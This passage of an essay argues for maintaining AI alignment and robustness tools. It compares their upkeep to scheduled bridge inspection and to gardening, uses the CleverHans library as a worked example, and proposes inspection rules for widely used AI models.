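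The United States began its national bridge inspections in 1971, four years after the collapse of the Silver Bridge killed 46 people. A qualified inspector normally visits every public road bridge longer than twenty feet once every 24 months. The inspector rates the deck, the supports and the structure above the supports from 0 to 9, and the results go into a public inventory. If a bridge has weakened, the authorities can limit vehicle weight instead of closing it. Fuel taxes provide regular funding, which the federal government divides among the states by formula.

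Public works inspectors file a dated report even when they find nothing wrong. Open-source reviewers mostly publish the faults they find, and bug bounties pay only for faults. When a library has no reported faults, users can't tell whether an expert has checked it or nobody has. Interpretability researchers have the same problem, because confirming that a library's numbers are right rarely makes a publishable paper.

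A government could maintain alignment tools by buying inspections and repairs under contract, as it does for bridges. The Sovereign Tech Agency already pays open-source maintainers through service contracts instead of grants. A contract for an alignment tool could require documentation, a security review and a list of the models and software versions the tool works with. The UK AI Security Institute's contract with Arcadia for Inspect Evals was a step in this direction, although it paid for too few hours.

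Inspectors could also record test coverage, the share of a program's code that its automatic tests run. *Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics* (Rahman, Watson and Eisty, 2026) found that coverage was low in scientific software overall, but higher and more consistent in sustainable projects. It isn't clear that tests make projects last, since a project with enough staff also has more time to write them.

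### Gardens

Some participants at the Ithaka S+R workshop compared open source to a rainforest that people use up without replacing, but this suggests that all software should survive. Others preferred a garden, "a space maintained by people for a purpose". Gardeners look after some plants for years and pull out others, and nobody considers pulling plants out a failure.

For alignment tools, this means someone who knows the field should regularly decide which tools to maintain, merge or archive. One workshop speaker compared code written for a single person to a cotton swab, which nobody expects to reuse. Gardening also includes training successors, and participants suggested having students do routine maintenance as part of their courses, supervised by mentors. The gardening comparison leaves open who should pay, and outsiders can't easily check a gardener's judgement.

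### Both comparisons applied to CleverHans

CleverHans is one of the 28 robustness tools in the study by Owotogbe and colleagues. It makes small changes to inputs, such as altering a few pixels in a picture, to test whether a model then gives a wrong answer. More than 6,400 people have starred it on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, but it was inactive in January 2026.

If CleverHans were treated like a bridge, someone would inspect it on a schedule, regardless of how popular it was. The inspector would install it with current software, rerun some published attacks and record which still gave the right results. If it worked only with old software, the inspector could approve it for checking old papers but not for testing a new model, much like setting a weight limit on a bridge. An inspection that took 40 hours at $60 an hour would cost $2,400, so inspecting all 28 tools once a year would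 cost $67,200, less than one full-time maintainer.

A gardener would first ask who still needs CleverHans. GitHub stars don't show this, because people rarely remove them when they stop using a tool. If another library, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, covered the same attacks, the gardener would archive CleverHans with a note directing users to that library. If a university course still depended on CleverHans, a supervised student could make the few repairs the course needed.

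For CleverHans, the gardener's question of whether anyone still needs the tool should come first, since even $2,400 a year is too much to spend on a tool nobody needs. The inspector's report matters more when someone uses a tool as evidence that a model is safe. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that such evidence include the tool's exact version, the date, the software it ran with and whether anyone was maintaining it. This information would be useful even after the tool was archived.

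Bridge rules also offer a precedent for inspecting closed models. A private company owns the Ambassador Bridge between Detroit and Canada, but federal inspection rules still apply because the public drives across it. A similar law for widely used AI models would give inspectors access whether or not the developer agreed. But inspectors would have to examine each major model before its release rather than every 24 months, and their tools would already have to work on it.
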